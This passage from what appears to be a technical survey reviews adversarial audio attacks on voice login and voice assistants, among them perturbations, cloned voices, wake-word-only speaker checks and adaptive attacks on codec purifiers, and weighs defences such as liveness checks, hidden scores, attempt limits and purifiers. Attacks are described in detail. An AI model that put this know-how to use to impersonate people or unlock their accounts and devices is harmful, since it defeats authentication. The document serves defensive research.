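Wang and colleagues tested Void, a detector of the first kind, with an iPhone. It let through none of the FAKEBOB recordings, 26% of plain replays and 18% of cloned voices (the figure in the paper's results table, though its text gives 10%). It also rejected 23% of live speech, often enough that customers would soon stop using voice login.

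Void was tested only on audio played through a loudspeaker. A file containing the impostor's own speech and a faint perturbation has no trace of a loudspeaker, so a detector like Void would probably accept it. A verifier therefore needs both liveness detection, to catch recordings played into the microphone, and sensor authentication, to block audio that bypasses it.

Playing an attack aloud makes purification harder, because the perturbation has to be louder. Wang and colleagues ran FAKEBOB recordings through the filters of WaveGuard, an older defence. Reducing the sampling rate and restoring it stopped all ten recordings submitted as files but only seven of ten played aloud. Quantisation stopped five recordings submitted as files and one played aloud. The filters that worked best also degraded the audio considerably.

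A random phrase can stop prepared recordings of any kind. The service displays a new sentence at each login, checks the words with speech recognition and checks the voice with the verifier. This is a spoken version of the one-time challenges that NIST recommends against replay. A recording of a fixed passphrase works until the customer changes the passphrase.

But an impostor can read the new sentence aloud, so the phrase only forces the attacker to prepare the perturbation quickly. A cloning program can also synthesise any sentence. An attack from 2020, mentioned in the 2025 dataset paper, uses a single perturbation for any recording, so the attacker would have nothing to compute at login. The phrase check also makes the login depend on a speech recogniser, which can be attacked too.

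### What a cloned-voice detector misses

A cloned-voice detector is a sensible safeguard against the most accessible attack, but it can miss an impostor's own speech with a perturbation added. The table shows what each safeguard should stop if it works as intended:

| Attack | Cloned-voice detector | Loudspeaker detector | Random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the owner, played aloud | No | Yes | Yes |
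| Cloned voice, played aloud | Yes | Yes | Only if synthesis is too slow |
| Cloned voice, sent as a file | Yes | No | Only if synthesis is too slow |
| Impostor's speech with a perturbation, played aloud | No | Yes | Only if preparation is too slow |
| Impostor's speech with a perturbation, sent as a file | No | No | Only if preparation is too slow |
| Live imitation of the owner | No | No | No |

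A perturbed audio file is the hardest attack to stop, and the defences in the earlier chapters are mainly for this case. However, a cloned-voice detector might catch the 2026 attack by Hwang and colleagues, because that attack synthesises its speech.

Commercial services have differed in how much of this they covered. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?*, the documentation for its Azure service, warns developers that the service is not meant to tell a live person from a recording or an imitation. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, Amazon's Voice ID, a service for call centres, could return a risk score for played-back or synthetic speech, but only if the customer had switched on fraud detection. That page does not mention adversarial perturbations.

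### Hiding scores and limiting attempts

A similarity score is much more useful to an attacker than a refusal. A thief may need 10,000 attempts to open a four-digit lock that only opens or stays shut. If the lock also displays how many digits are correct, the thief can work out one digit at a time and needs at most 37. A verifier's score helps an attacker in the same way, because it shows whether each attempt came closer to the owner's voice. A refusal gives almost no information when the recording scores far below the threshold.

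In the 2026 paper, Hwang and colleagues explain that cloud providers return scores so that clients can set their own thresholds. A bank, for example, may accept a moderately good match for checking a balance but require a better one for a transfer. The bank can apply these thresholds on its own server without passing the score to the customer's app. Hiding the score is harder when the comparison runs on the phone, because an attacker who controls the phone may be able to read the score before the app applies the threshold.

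NIST nevertheless recommends comparing biometrics on the user's device, because a central system can be attacked on a larger scale. An attacker who needs the victim's phone can attack only one victim at a time. The two recommendations protect against different attackers, and a service that compares voices centrally has more reason to guard its scores.

Limiting attempts complements hiding scores. For the biometrics it permits, NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has an adequate check for fakes presented to the sensor. After that, the system must delay each attempt by at least 30 seconds, and after 50 failures in total (100 with the check) it must switch off biometric login.

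Those limits would stop FAKEBOB, which needs thousands of queries, and the slower version of the attack by Hwang and colleagues, which needs about 500. They might not stop the faster version, which needs only 50 and would be delayed by less than 23 minutes. A service that exposes scores would therefore need a much lower limit, while one that hides them could rely on the NIST limits to block the much slower attacks that use only acceptances and refusals.

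NIST also advises services to reset the count of failed attempts after a successful login. An owner who logs in every day would then keep erasing someone else's failed attempts, so a service should also keep a longer-term count that successful logins don't reset.

Neither safeguard does much against a transfer attack, which needs no queries to the target.

### A second factor, and a ban on voice

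A second factor helps against every attack in the table, because even a perfect imitation of the voice is no longer enough to open the account. NIST permits biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a phone that holds a secret key. It also requires the service to offer an option without biometrics.

Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for this caution. A biometric comparison yields a probability, while a password or key is either right or wrong. Biometric traits are also not secrets, since others can often obtain them online or without consent. And the usual accuracy figures do not account for someone trying to impersonate the user.

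The last reason applies directly to adversarial audio. NIST requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000, but testers measure it with impostors who make no effort to deceive the system. In the 2026 tests, ECAPA-TDNN falsely accepted one such impostor in 80 at its equal-error threshold. A stricter threshold would lower that rate, but the rate still would not measure how the verifier behaves under attack.

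The rule for voice is that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used", so no defence described in this reference would make a voice verifier compliant. The clause gives no reason, although it appears in the section on detecting fakes presented to a sensor. The same section allows face, fingerprint and iris recognition, and requires a check for fakes only for faces.

The guideline covers people logging in to US government systems over a network. It does not address physical access, such as a voice-controlled door. Other organisations may follow it voluntarily, so a bank could still use voice with a registered phone. The voice check would matter mainly if someone stole the phone, and a PIN could protect against that without being open to adversarial audio. Voice is easier to justify for convenience, or for customers who find it hard to type.

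### The withdrawal of two cloud services

Two large providers have announced the end of their voice login services. Microsoft said it would retire speaker recognition on Azure on September 30, 2025, after which applications could not use it. A post on Microsoft's forum leaves some doubt about whether this happened on time. Gouri (2025), in *Speaker Recognition API returns "Unauthorized"*, reported in December that the service had refused a request because the account lacked approval. The accepted reply explained how to apply for access and did not mention retirement.

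Amazon launched Voice ID in 2021. AWS, its cloud division, closed the service to new customers on May 20, 2025 and planned to end access for existing customers on May 20, 2026. Voice ID no longer appears in *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of services awaiting shutdown, which has entries from as late as September 2026. Its absence is consistent with a completed withdrawal but does not confirm it.

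Neither company's notice cites adversarial attacks or cloned voices as the reason. Amazon recommended that its customers move to Pindrop, another voice authentication provider, so it was not advising them to stop using the technology. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025), the fraud consultant Simon Marchand blamed Amazon's lack of expertise and investment.

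## The attack on both tasks and the argument for a joint defence

A voice login only has to decide who is speaking. A voice control system, such as a smart speaker or a phone assistant, also acts on what the person says, so it needs a speech recogniser as well as a speaker check, and an attacker can target either one. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, a paper from January, argue that these systems need defences covering both. Their argument has four steps:

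1. A voice control system runs a command only if it recognises the words and accepts the speaker.
2. An attack on one model alone therefore poses little threat, because the other check still blocks it.
3. A single perturbation can affect both models at once.
4. Voice control systems therefore urgently need dual-task defences.

DUAP stands for "dual-task universal adversarial perturbation". "Universal" means that the attacker can add the same sound to any recording instead of computing a new one each time.

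The experiments partly support step 3, though less strongly than the headline figures suggest. Step 2 is wrong for several kinds of attacker, who need to fool only one model. These attackers are a better reason to protect both models than the dual-task attack is.

### Why one sound can act on two models

Speech recognisers are designed to ignore who is speaking, and speaker models to ignore the words. Sun and colleagues reasoned that the two depend on largely different features of the sound, so an attacker could change both sets of features without one change undoing the other. To check this, they computed each attack's gradient for the same perturbation and measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosines clustered tightly around zero, so the gradients were nearly at right angles.

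The cosine $c$ determines how much an attacker loses by pursuing both goals. Suppose a small change of size $r$, spent entirely on one model, advances that attack by $r$ units. If the attacker divides the change equally between the two directions, each attack advances by

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

If the gradients pointed in opposite directions ($c = -1$), neither attack would advance. If they were at right angles ($c = 0$), each would advance by $0.71\,r$, so the attacker would need a perturbation only about 1.4 times as large to make the same progress on both models as on one alone.

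But one would also expect right angles from two unrelated directions. A three-second perturbation has 48,000 samples, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.005. The result shows that the two attacks don't conflict, which is all the attacker needs, but not that the models rely on separate features of speech. Gradients also describe only the effects of very small changes, and the finished perturbation is extremely large, so the attack's own results are better evidence for step 3.

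### The published results

Sun and colleagues tested the perturbation on five speech recognisers, including commercial services from Tencent, Alibaba and iFlytek, and on six speaker models, including ECAPA-TDNN. They compared it with four earlier universal attacks. Two of these target speech recognition (AdvDDoS and an attack by Zong and colleagues), and two target speaker recognition (one by Xie and colleagues, the other by Hanina and colleagues). Predicted quality is a computer model's estimate of how listeners would rate the sound on a scale from 1 to 5:

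| Attack | Built for | Speech disrupted, three commercial services | Named as the target speaker, six models | Signal-to-noise ratio | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong | Speech | 100% | 0% | −21.83 dB | 0.85 |
| AdvDDoS | Speech | 18.0–54.4% | 0–3.4% on five, 58.6% on the i-vector model | −10.22 dB | 1.14 |
| Xie | Speaker | 0–7.3% | 0–73.4% | 11.89 dB | 1.91 |
| Hanina | Speaker | 0% | 4.3–99.0% | 21.73 dB | 2.89 |
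| DUAP | Both | 60.0–84.2% | 99.9–100% | −6.96 dB | 1.63 |

DUAP is the only attack with high success rates on both tasks. It also worked on models not used to compute it, including three of the six speaker models and all three commercial services. By contrast, *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, found that earlier attacks almost always failed to transfer from one model to another.

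Loudness probably explains part of the difference. DUAP is about 19 to 29 dB louder, relative to the speech, than the two speaker attacks it outperformed, and louder perturbations also transferred better in the 2019 FAKEBOB tests. The comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of loudness.

### What counted as success

For speech recognition, an attack succeeded if the character error rate, which is like the WER but counts characters instead of words, was at least 0.5. "Open the door" has 13 characters including the spaces, so seven wrong, missing or added characters would be enough. The published success rates therefore measure how often the transcript was garbled, not how often the recogniser produced a command the attacker chose.

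This matters because of step 1. If a system runs a command only when it recognises the words, a garbled command doesn't run. An attack that succeeds by both of the paper's measures makes the system attribute unintelligible speech to the target speaker. That might annoy the owner, but it doesn't get the attacker's command run.

The speaker test was closed-set identification among 81 enrolled people, so the target speaker only had to outscore the other 80 and did not have to reach a threshold. The 99.9% figure therefore does not measure how often a verifier would accept an impostor.

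The speaker test also used the same target speaker for all 800 recordings. At −6.96 dB, the perturbation has five times the power of the speech, so most of the speaker model's input is the same sound every time. This makes it less surprising that the model produces the same output every time. A fuller test would use many target speakers and a threshold.

The success rate for speech recognition comes from 150 LibriSpeech recordings, while the rate for speaker recognition comes from 800 recordings in VCTK, another collection of read English. Nobody measured how often both attacks succeeded on the same recording. This gap is less serious than the others. If the speaker rate of 99.9% also held for the LibriSpeech recordings, the speaker attack would fail on at most 0.1% of them, so both attacks would succeed together on at least 59.9% with the iFlytek service.

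### A very loud perturbation

The white-box attacks on ECAPA-TDNN in the earlier chapters had an average signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB. DUAP's perturbation has about 5,000 times as much power, relative to the speech, as one at 30 dB. It does damage the audio less than the other attacks that disrupt speech recognition, as Sun and colleagues say, but anyone listening would hear it. They included a component meant to hide the perturbation beneath the speech, but it raised the predicted quality only from 1.625 to 1.632.

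At this volume, ordinary noise might also garble many transcripts. The paper does not test random noise at the same level, so it is unclear how much of the disruption comes from the perturbation's design rather than its loudness. In 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, Siri missed most wake words even when the noise was weaker than the speech. DUAP's perturbation is 7 dB stronger than the speech, so a real assistant might not respond to its wake word at all.

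DUAP's volume also changes which defences make sense. Added noise protected ECAPA-TDNN because it had at least 119 times the power of the perturbation. To keep that ratio against DUAP, the noise would need about 600 times the power of the speech, which would make both the speaker and the words unrecognisable. But a service could reject a recording attacked with DUAP simply because it is too noisy. Sun and colleagues tested no defences, not even a check on recording quality. They also report no tests on a complete voice control system or with the audio played through a loudspeaker.

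### Whether attacks on one task leave the other alone

The near-zero success rates for single-task attacks are meant to show that an attacker needs a dual-task perturbation. But the test for success is stricter for the speaker model, which must identify the speaker as one chosen person, than for the speech recognition model, where any garbled transcript counts.

The attack by Zong and colleagues scored 0% on all six speaker models, but its perturbation has about 150 times the power of the speech. The models are very unlikely to have still recognised the real speakers through that. More likely, they identified the wrong person, which didn't count as a success because that person wasn't the chosen target. Either check would lock out an owner trying to use the system.

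The speaker attacks were much quieter than DUAP, and Sun and colleagues say that such faint perturbations are too weak to disrupt speech recognition. The attacks' low success rates against speech recognition may therefore reflect their low volume as much as the fact that they were designed for a different task.

Tests of DUAP with parts removed support the same conclusion. When the researchers computed the perturbation without the speech goal, it still disrupted 23.6% of transcripts on average. Without the speaker goal, the speaker models still identified the speaker as the target in 25.9% of cases, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The full attack reached 85.6% and 99.9%, respectively.

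AdvDDoS is the other exception. Although it was built only to disrupt speech recognition, the i-vector model classified its recordings as the target speaker 58.6% of the time. Perhaps that model tends to assign very noisy recordings to one particular speaker, who happened to be the target. This is another reason to prefer a test with a threshold.

### Which check the attacker has to beat

Suppose, though, that someone builds a better dual-task attack, one that produces a chosen command and passes a real verifier. Step 4 would still not follow from step 1. If both checks must pass, then

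$$P(\text{command runs}) \le \min\big(P(\text{words accepted}),\; P(\text{speaker accepted})\big)$$

A speaker check that stops 98% of attacks limits an intruder to a 2% success rate, even if the intruder has complete control over the transcript. Sun and colleagues use the same reasoning in step 2, where they say the system blocks an intruder who fails either check. By that reasoning, a defender needs only one robust check against an attacker who has to beat both.

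The case for protecting both models comes from attackers who do not have to beat both:

| Attacker's aim | Must fool the speech recogniser? | Must fool the speaker check? | Robust check that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak a command as an impostor | No | Yes | Speaker |
| Turn the owner's recorded speech into another command | Yes | No | Speech |
| Hide a command in music or a stranger's speech | Yes | Yes | Either |
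| Stop the owner's command from running | One of the two is enough | One of the two is enough | Neither alone |
| Give a command after the owner's wake word, if the system checks only that word | No | No | Neither |

Only an attacker who hides a command needs a dual-task perturbation, and either check can stop that attacker. The attacks in the first two rows require different defences, so a system exposed to both attacks needs both defences.

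### An impostor who speaks the command

An impostor can say "open the door", and the speech recogniser will transcribe this ordinary command correctly, so only the speaker check can stop the attack. The attacker therefore benefits from a perturbation that changes the apparent speaker without affecting speech recognition.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*, tested this against a system with more checks than Sun and colleagues assume. They modelled the system on the Alipay and China Construction Bank apps, which send the user an unpredictable text to read aloud. The apps then check for signs of playback, compare the voice with the enrolled one and compare the words with the text.

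The researchers had a copy of the speaker model but treated the other two checks as unknown. In a meeting room, a laptop played the perturbation while an impostor read sentences that had not been used to compute it. When both people were men, the speaker model accepted the impostor every time. Google's speech recogniser had a word error rate of 14.97%, compared with 11.42% for the same person without the perturbation. Random noise with the same peak level raised the rate to 17.77%, so the perturbation caused fewer recognition errors than noise did.

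Zhang and colleagues designed the perturbation to have little effect on the transcript, whereas DUAP's attacker wants the opposite. An attacker who has to read a requested text needs the words to be transcribed correctly.

The experiment had only three volunteers, and the 100% figure applies only to the speaker check. The replay detector passed 67.7% of the recordings, so at most about two thirds of attempts could have got through all three checks. Even so, the result contradicts the claim that an attack on one task is insufficient. The replay detector, which is neither a speaker nor a speech defence, did the most to stop the attack.

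Attacks on the speaker check alone have also worked against commercial products. *QFA2SR* (2023) tested the transfer attack mentioned in the previous chapter by playing recordings from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room with an air conditioner running. The attack succeeded in 60% of attempts on Google Assistant, 46% on Siri and 70% on TMall Genie, Alibaba's assistant. Six volunteers had enrolled their voices on the assistants by speaking fixed phrases. In the same year, Wang and colleagues played FAKEBOB recordings to Siri and Google's assistant and none worked, so the choice of attack matters a great deal.

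In none of these cases would a more robust speech recogniser have helped. It would only have transcribed the impostor's command more reliably.

### A recording of the owner that passes both checks

Researchers had attacked both speech and speaker recognition models before DUAP. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, distorted recordings so that people heard noise while the models still recognised the original. They found audio that worked against each of the ten speech recognisers and two Microsoft speaker services they tested.

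One of those services, Azure's verification, first checked that the recording contained the requested phrase and then compared the voice. The distorted recordings passed, so an attack had already succeeded in 2019 against the kind of system described in step 1.

But the attackers started from a recording of the victim saying the right phrase, which would have passed both checks without any distortion. They added the distortion to keep people nearby from noticing. Neither model made the kind of mistake that matters here, and making them more resistant to small perturbations would not obviously have stopped the attack. A replay detector or a new phrase at each login would address it more directly.

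### Altering the owner's own words

An attacker who has a recording of the owner saying something harmless can perturb it so that the speech recogniser transcribes it as a command. Even a perfect speaker verifier would give no protection, because the voice is the owner's and the verifier should accept it.

An attack on the words might, however, disturb the voice enough for the verifier to notice. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, measured this with recordings of 109 speakers. They attacked DeepSpeech, an openly available speech recogniser, until it transcribed each recording as a chosen phrase, then gave the altered audio to two speaker models. They set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would pass. The table gives the share of altered recordings that still matched the right speaker:

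| Phrase the recogniser heard | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 100% | 100% |
| "Open the door" | 100% | 100% |
| "Call emergency services" | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| A 19-word sentence full of awkward consonants | 44.4% | 71.6% |

Dar and colleagues call the change in the voice "identity drift" and conclude that attacks on speech recognition compromise both kinds of system at once. For a voice control system, the data better support the opposite conclusion. Useful commands are short, and in short recordings the speaker remained recognisable after the attack. When the voice did drift, the verifier became more likely to reject the recording, which helps the defender. The attack also did not shift the voice towards a chosen person, so it would not let the attacker pass as somebody else.

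The 100% figures are probably slightly too high. Each altered recording was compared with its own unaltered version, which is an easier match than a separate enrolment recording made on another day. With about 109 recordings per phrase, a true failure rate of nearly 3% could still have produced no failures. The attack was also white-box and digital, so the results do not show how often it would work on a commercial assistant or when played through the air.

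A speaker check therefore gives little protection against this attack, and the system needs a defence for its speech recogniser. The attack affects only speech recognition, but it still supports protecting both models, so the argument for a joint defence does not depend on a perturbation that works against both tasks.

### Blocking a command

An attacker who wants to stop the owner's command from running has the easiest job, because the two-check rule now works in the attacker's favour:

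$$P(\text{owner blocked}) \ge \max\big(P(\text{words misheard}),\; P(\text{speaker rejected})\big)$$

If a perturbation garbles 84% of transcripts, at least 84% of the owner's commands fail, however good the verifier is. Adding a second check makes a system harder to break into but easier to disable, so both models need protection if the owner's commands are to work. The failure of those commands is the harm that DUAP's results come closest to demonstrating, because Sun and colleagues measured garbled transcripts.

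Attacks on speech recognition alone can also keep the owner's command from running. Zong and colleagues' attack disrupted every transcript on all three commercial services, and AdvDDoS disrupted up to 54.4%. If that is the attacker's only goal, making the system identify the speaker as a particular other person adds nothing.

The attack is also hard to defend against. Someone willing to play a sound with five times the power of the owner's speech could probably have much the same effect with a loud radio. A more robust model would help against perturbations too faint for the owner to hear, but no model can recover words that the noise has completely covered. For anything urgent, such as calling an ambulance or switching off an alarm, a button that works without the microphone is more dependable.

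### Speaker checks that cover only the wake word

Step 1 also assumes that the speaker check covers the command. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020), which is mainly about using laser light to make microphones register sound, found that this was false on phones and tablets. Google's and Apple's assistants compared the speaker with the owner only for the wake word, such as "Hey Siri". If a woman had enrolled and the wake word was in her voice, the devices then executed a command spoken by a man.

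On such a device, the two checks apply to different stretches of audio:

- For the wake word, the system asks whether the right person said it.
- For the command, it asks only what the words are.

An intruder who gets past the first check can then speak normally. The speech recogniser is working correctly when it transcribes the intruder's command, so a defence against adversarial perturbations does nothing at this stage, whether it covers one task or both. An attacker could also wait for the owner to say the wake word and then interfere with the command that follows. Only a more robust recogniser would help against that attack, because it targets speech recognition alone.

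The wake-word check itself was weak. Sugawara and colleagues tested four phones and tablets with 18 off-the-shelf synthetic English voices, and each device accepted at least one as its owner's.

Smart speakers had even less protection and often lacked the second check in step 1. Speaker recognition was off by default and was mainly meant to personalise answers. With it switched on, Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases by people whose voices they did not recognise, but let those people unlock doors.

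The assistants protected some sensitive commands in other ways. The Siri and Alexa apps required the user to unlock the phone first, and some smart speakers asked for a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong PINs before it required the phone app. Google Assistant left PIN checks to the makers of the connected devices, and some devices let an attacker keep guessing. Anyone nearby can also overhear a spoken PIN.

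The direct remedy is to extend the speaker check to the whole command. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (2017) had already proposed a system, VAuth, that checks every stretch of speech in a session. It passes on only the parts of the microphone signal that it can match to speech from the owner's throat, so a man's command after a woman's wake word would not reach the assistant.

### What the later assistant tests add

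By 2024, Alexa gave its apps a measure of how well a speaker matched the identified user. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) describes four levels, from 0 for little or no match to 300 for a close one. Each app can set the level it requires. Amazon did not claim that this was biometric authentication.

He and colleagues tested Alexa with commands assembled from short pieces of a person's other recorded speech. Alexa recognised the command in 169 of 180 tests and returned the highest match level for 19 of the 20 user profiles. These commands passed both checks without adversarial perturbation.

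The match level was also poor at keeping other people out. When the researchers sent commands made from one person's voice to an Alexa account set up for someone else of the same sex, 53 of 180 pairings got one of the two highest levels. An app that accepted the second-highest level would have accepted all 53. The profiles came from synthetic voices and the audio went to Alexa digitally, so rates for real households could differ, but a speaker check this lenient cannot be the only robust defence against an intruder.

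Google's and Apple's assistants checked only the wake word on devices tested before 2020, but the 2024 study does not show whether they still do, and the practice is not established for assistants in 2026. The study also did not test whether Alexa would accept a wake word in one voice and a command in another. Anyone relying on an assistant to control a lock could test it by having the owner say the wake word and someone else say the command.

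### Defences that researchers test on one task at a time

Sun and colleagues have better support for their claim that researchers have mostly treated the two tasks separately. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey covering robots and other systems that act in the physical world, sorts audio defences by whether they protect a speech recogniser or a speaker verifier, and describes none as protecting both.

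Defences are divided between speech recognition and speaker verification partly out of habit. The survey lists AudioPure under speech recognition, although Bai and colleagues tested the same purifier on speaker verification. One purifier could serve both models, since it works on the recording itself. It might not protect both, however, because noise that a verifier tolerates may make a recogniser miss some of the words. For example, the added noise that protected ECAPA-TDNN nearly doubled Whisper's WER on the attacked recordings.

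The designers of a voice control system that needs two defences therefore have to test both on the same audio, against attackers who target whichever model is weaker. They cannot just combine the best result from each field.

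## Designs for defending both tasks together

No one appears to have published a defence designed for both speech recognition and speaker verification and tested against attacks on both. Most of the parts exist, because researchers have developed similar purifiers, detectors and training methods for each task. A designer could put one purifier in front of both models, use one detector to monitor the transcript and the speaker score, train both models on adversarial recordings, or require the speaker check to use the exact audio that contains the command.

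### One purifier for both models

To measure how purifiers affect the words, Bai and colleagues had Whisper transcribe purified speech from two collections. VoxCeleb has no written transcripts, so they compared Whisper's output with its own transcript of the untouched recording. The LibriSpeech recordings carried no attack:

| Purifier | WER, attacked VoxCeleb | Verifier's EER, attacked VoxCeleb | WER, genuine LibriSpeech |
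|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.69% | 69.35% | 3.88% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 8.49% | 3.80% | 3.20% |
| AudioPure | 8.64% | 3.85% | 3.20% |
| SpeechTokenizer codec | 10.06% | 9.85% | 3.10% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 23.69% | 6.70% | 6.58% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 6.15% | 4.45% | 3.14% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 9.61% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| PnP-Diff followed by AudioPure | 5.94% | 4.35% | 3.02% |
| PnP-Diff followed by its own denoiser | 5.80% | 5.45% | 4.83% |

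The perturbations in the VoxCeleb recordings targeted ECAPA-TDNN, not speech recognition. The table therefore shows how much each purifier harms speech recognition, but not whether it would defend against attacks on it.

If word errors were independent, a four-word command would be transcribed correctly 83% of the time with no purifier, 78% with one-step PnP-Diff and 34% with PnP-Gaussian. Yet PnP-Gaussian protects the verifier fairly well. The verifier still recognises most speakers even though PnP-Gaussian's output contains about nine times as much distortion as speech, measured by power. Its training measured only whether the speaker stayed recognisable, so it did not penalise damage to the words.

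On LibriSpeech, most purifiers slightly lowered the WER, which is surprising because they add noise. Whisper sometimes invents text, and a few invented passages in its transcripts of the untouched set could explain the drop. Differences of less than a point in the LibriSpeech WER probably mean little. Sound quality was also a poor predictor of transcription accuracy. PnP-Diff's own denoiser raised the PESQ quality score on LibriSpeech from 1.43 to 3.27, but also raised the WER.

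An obvious extension, which nobody seems to have tried, is to add the words to PnP's training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{both}} = \mathcal{L} + \mu\left(\ell(\hat x, w) + \ell(\hat x^{\text{adv}}, w)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the existing loss, $\ell$ is the recogniser's loss for the true words $w$, and $\mu$ sets the weight of $\ell$. The training recordings would have to include attacks on the recogniser, or the network would learn to preserve the words without learning to defend them against attack.

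### Purifiers tested on attacked words

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, used an AudioPure-style diffusion purifier to protect DeepSpeech. They took 900 sentences from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection, and perturbed each one to try to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as a chosen phrase, such as "open all doors". The attacker did not know about the purifier. These are the results for sentences of six to seven seconds:

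| Diffusion steps | Attacker's exact phrase transcribed | Characters correct, genuine speech | Characters correct, attacked speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33% | 86.07% | 24.67% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 73.99% | 35.58% |
| 2 | 0% | 64.84% | 40.05% |
| 4 | 0% | 52.16% | 44.90% |

Two steps stopped every attack but did not recover the owner's words. At best, the recogniser got fewer than half the characters of an attacked sentence right. This purifier would keep an attacker from turning a harmless sentence into a command, but would do little for an owner whose command an attacker is trying to block. The success measure also favours the defence, because it counts an attack as successful only if the transcription matches the attacker's command exactly. A near match such as "open all the doors" counts as a failure, even though a system that accepts it as the same command would still run it.

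The harm to genuine speech depends on the recogniser as well as the purifier. According to the paper's noise schedule, the first step adds noise at σ = 0.01. That level left Whisper's transcripts of LibriSpeech intact but reduced DeepSpeech's accuracy by 12 percentage points. The recordings also differed, but DeepSpeech is a much older model, and a recogniser that performs badly on noisy speech will perform badly with any purifier that relies on adding noise.

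Neural codecs harmed the words less. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, attacked small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 with 100 steps of PGD. The attacker could change each sample by up to 0.001 of full scale (about 33 units) and only wanted to garble the transcript:

| Defence | WER, Whisper | WER, wav2vec 2.0 |
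|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| DAC codec | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| EnCodec codec | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| Mimi codec | 8.94% | 5.17% |

Uniform random noise with the same limit barely reduced either model's accuracy, so the damage came from the design of the perturbation. Compressing the attacked audio with MP3 or Opus, which use hand-designed rules, made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than it did under the attack alone.

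Choosing the nearest codebook entry is a form of rounding, so, like quantisation, it gives an adaptive attacker no useful gradient. Prescott and colleagues first tried the usual substitute, which leaves the codec out of the gradient calculation. With a perturbation limit five times as large as in the table, Whisper's WER was only about 7% with each of the three codecs. The smaller attack that ignored the codec had produced a higher WER, so the substitute was giving misleading gradients.

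They then replaced the choice of a single entry with a weighted average of all entries while computing the gradient. For a vector $r$ and codebook entries $e_j$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau)}$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is high, many entries contribute to the average. As $\tau$ falls, the average approaches the nearest entry, which the real codec uses. The attack lowers $\tau$ gradually, so it has a useful gradient early on and a close approximation of the codec by the end.

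This attack raised the WER substantially at most settings and largely removed the advantage of moderate compression, which had looked best against an attacker who ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the attack for each codec, so a stronger version probably exists. The same method could supply the gradient for an adaptive test of codecs in speaker verification, which the 2026 tests on ECAPA-TDNN lacked.

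There is little reason to use one purifier for both models. The system already runs two models on each recording, so it can give each its own purified copy, and PnP-Diff and the codecs are fast enough to make this practical. The main advantage of a shared purifier is simplicity, but it has to compromise between preserving the voice and preserving the words.

### One detector for the transcript and the speaker score

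*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses a close counterpart of score-change detection for speech recognition. It transcribes each recording before and after processing it, and rejects the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. The difference is the number of changed characters divided by the length of the longer transcript.

They tested five operations on 100 Common Voice recordings against three attacks that aimed for a chosen phrase and one universal perturbation that only garbled the transcript. The attackers did not know about the detector. Accuracy here is the share of genuine and attacked recordings that it labelled correctly:

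| Operation | Accuracy, chosen-phrase attacks | Accuracy, universal perturbation | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate and restore it | 100% | 88% | 0.148 s |
| Quantisation | 95–99% | 88% | 0.001 s |
| Filtering | 99.5–100% | 86% | 0.035 s |
| Rebuild from the spectrogram | 100% | 92% | 0.569 s |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 0.781 s |

The times are averages per recording on an ordinary processor, where DeepSpeech itself took 2.54 seconds. The system also has to transcribe each recording twice, though it can do this in parallel.

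Universal perturbations were the hardest for WaveGuard to detect. Hussain and colleagues explain that these perturbations distort the original words instead of replacing them with a very different phrase. A slight change in a garbled transcript is less noticeable than the disappearance of a command. DUAP also garbles transcripts, so WaveGuard's lower detection figures for universal perturbations are the relevant ones.

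A joint detector would process the recording once, then compare both the speaker scores and the transcripts from before and after. Choosing the operation is harder than for either task alone, as linear predictive coding shows. It predicts each sample from the 20 before it, which captures the shape of the vocal tract and therefore the speech sounds. To rebuild the audio, WaveGuard drives that model with random noise in place of the vibration of the vocal cords. The result should resemble whispering, with the words intact but the pitch gone. A verifier's score would probably change a great deal even for the owner, so the operation would be a poor choice for speaker verification.

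Hussain and colleagues report that linear predictive coding and rebuilding the audio from its spectrogram also held up best against an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to make the system transcribe a chosen phrase. The attacker had to add clearly audible noise to get past them. In 2018, Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the same part of the full transcript. Later researchers fooled it every time in the same kind of test.

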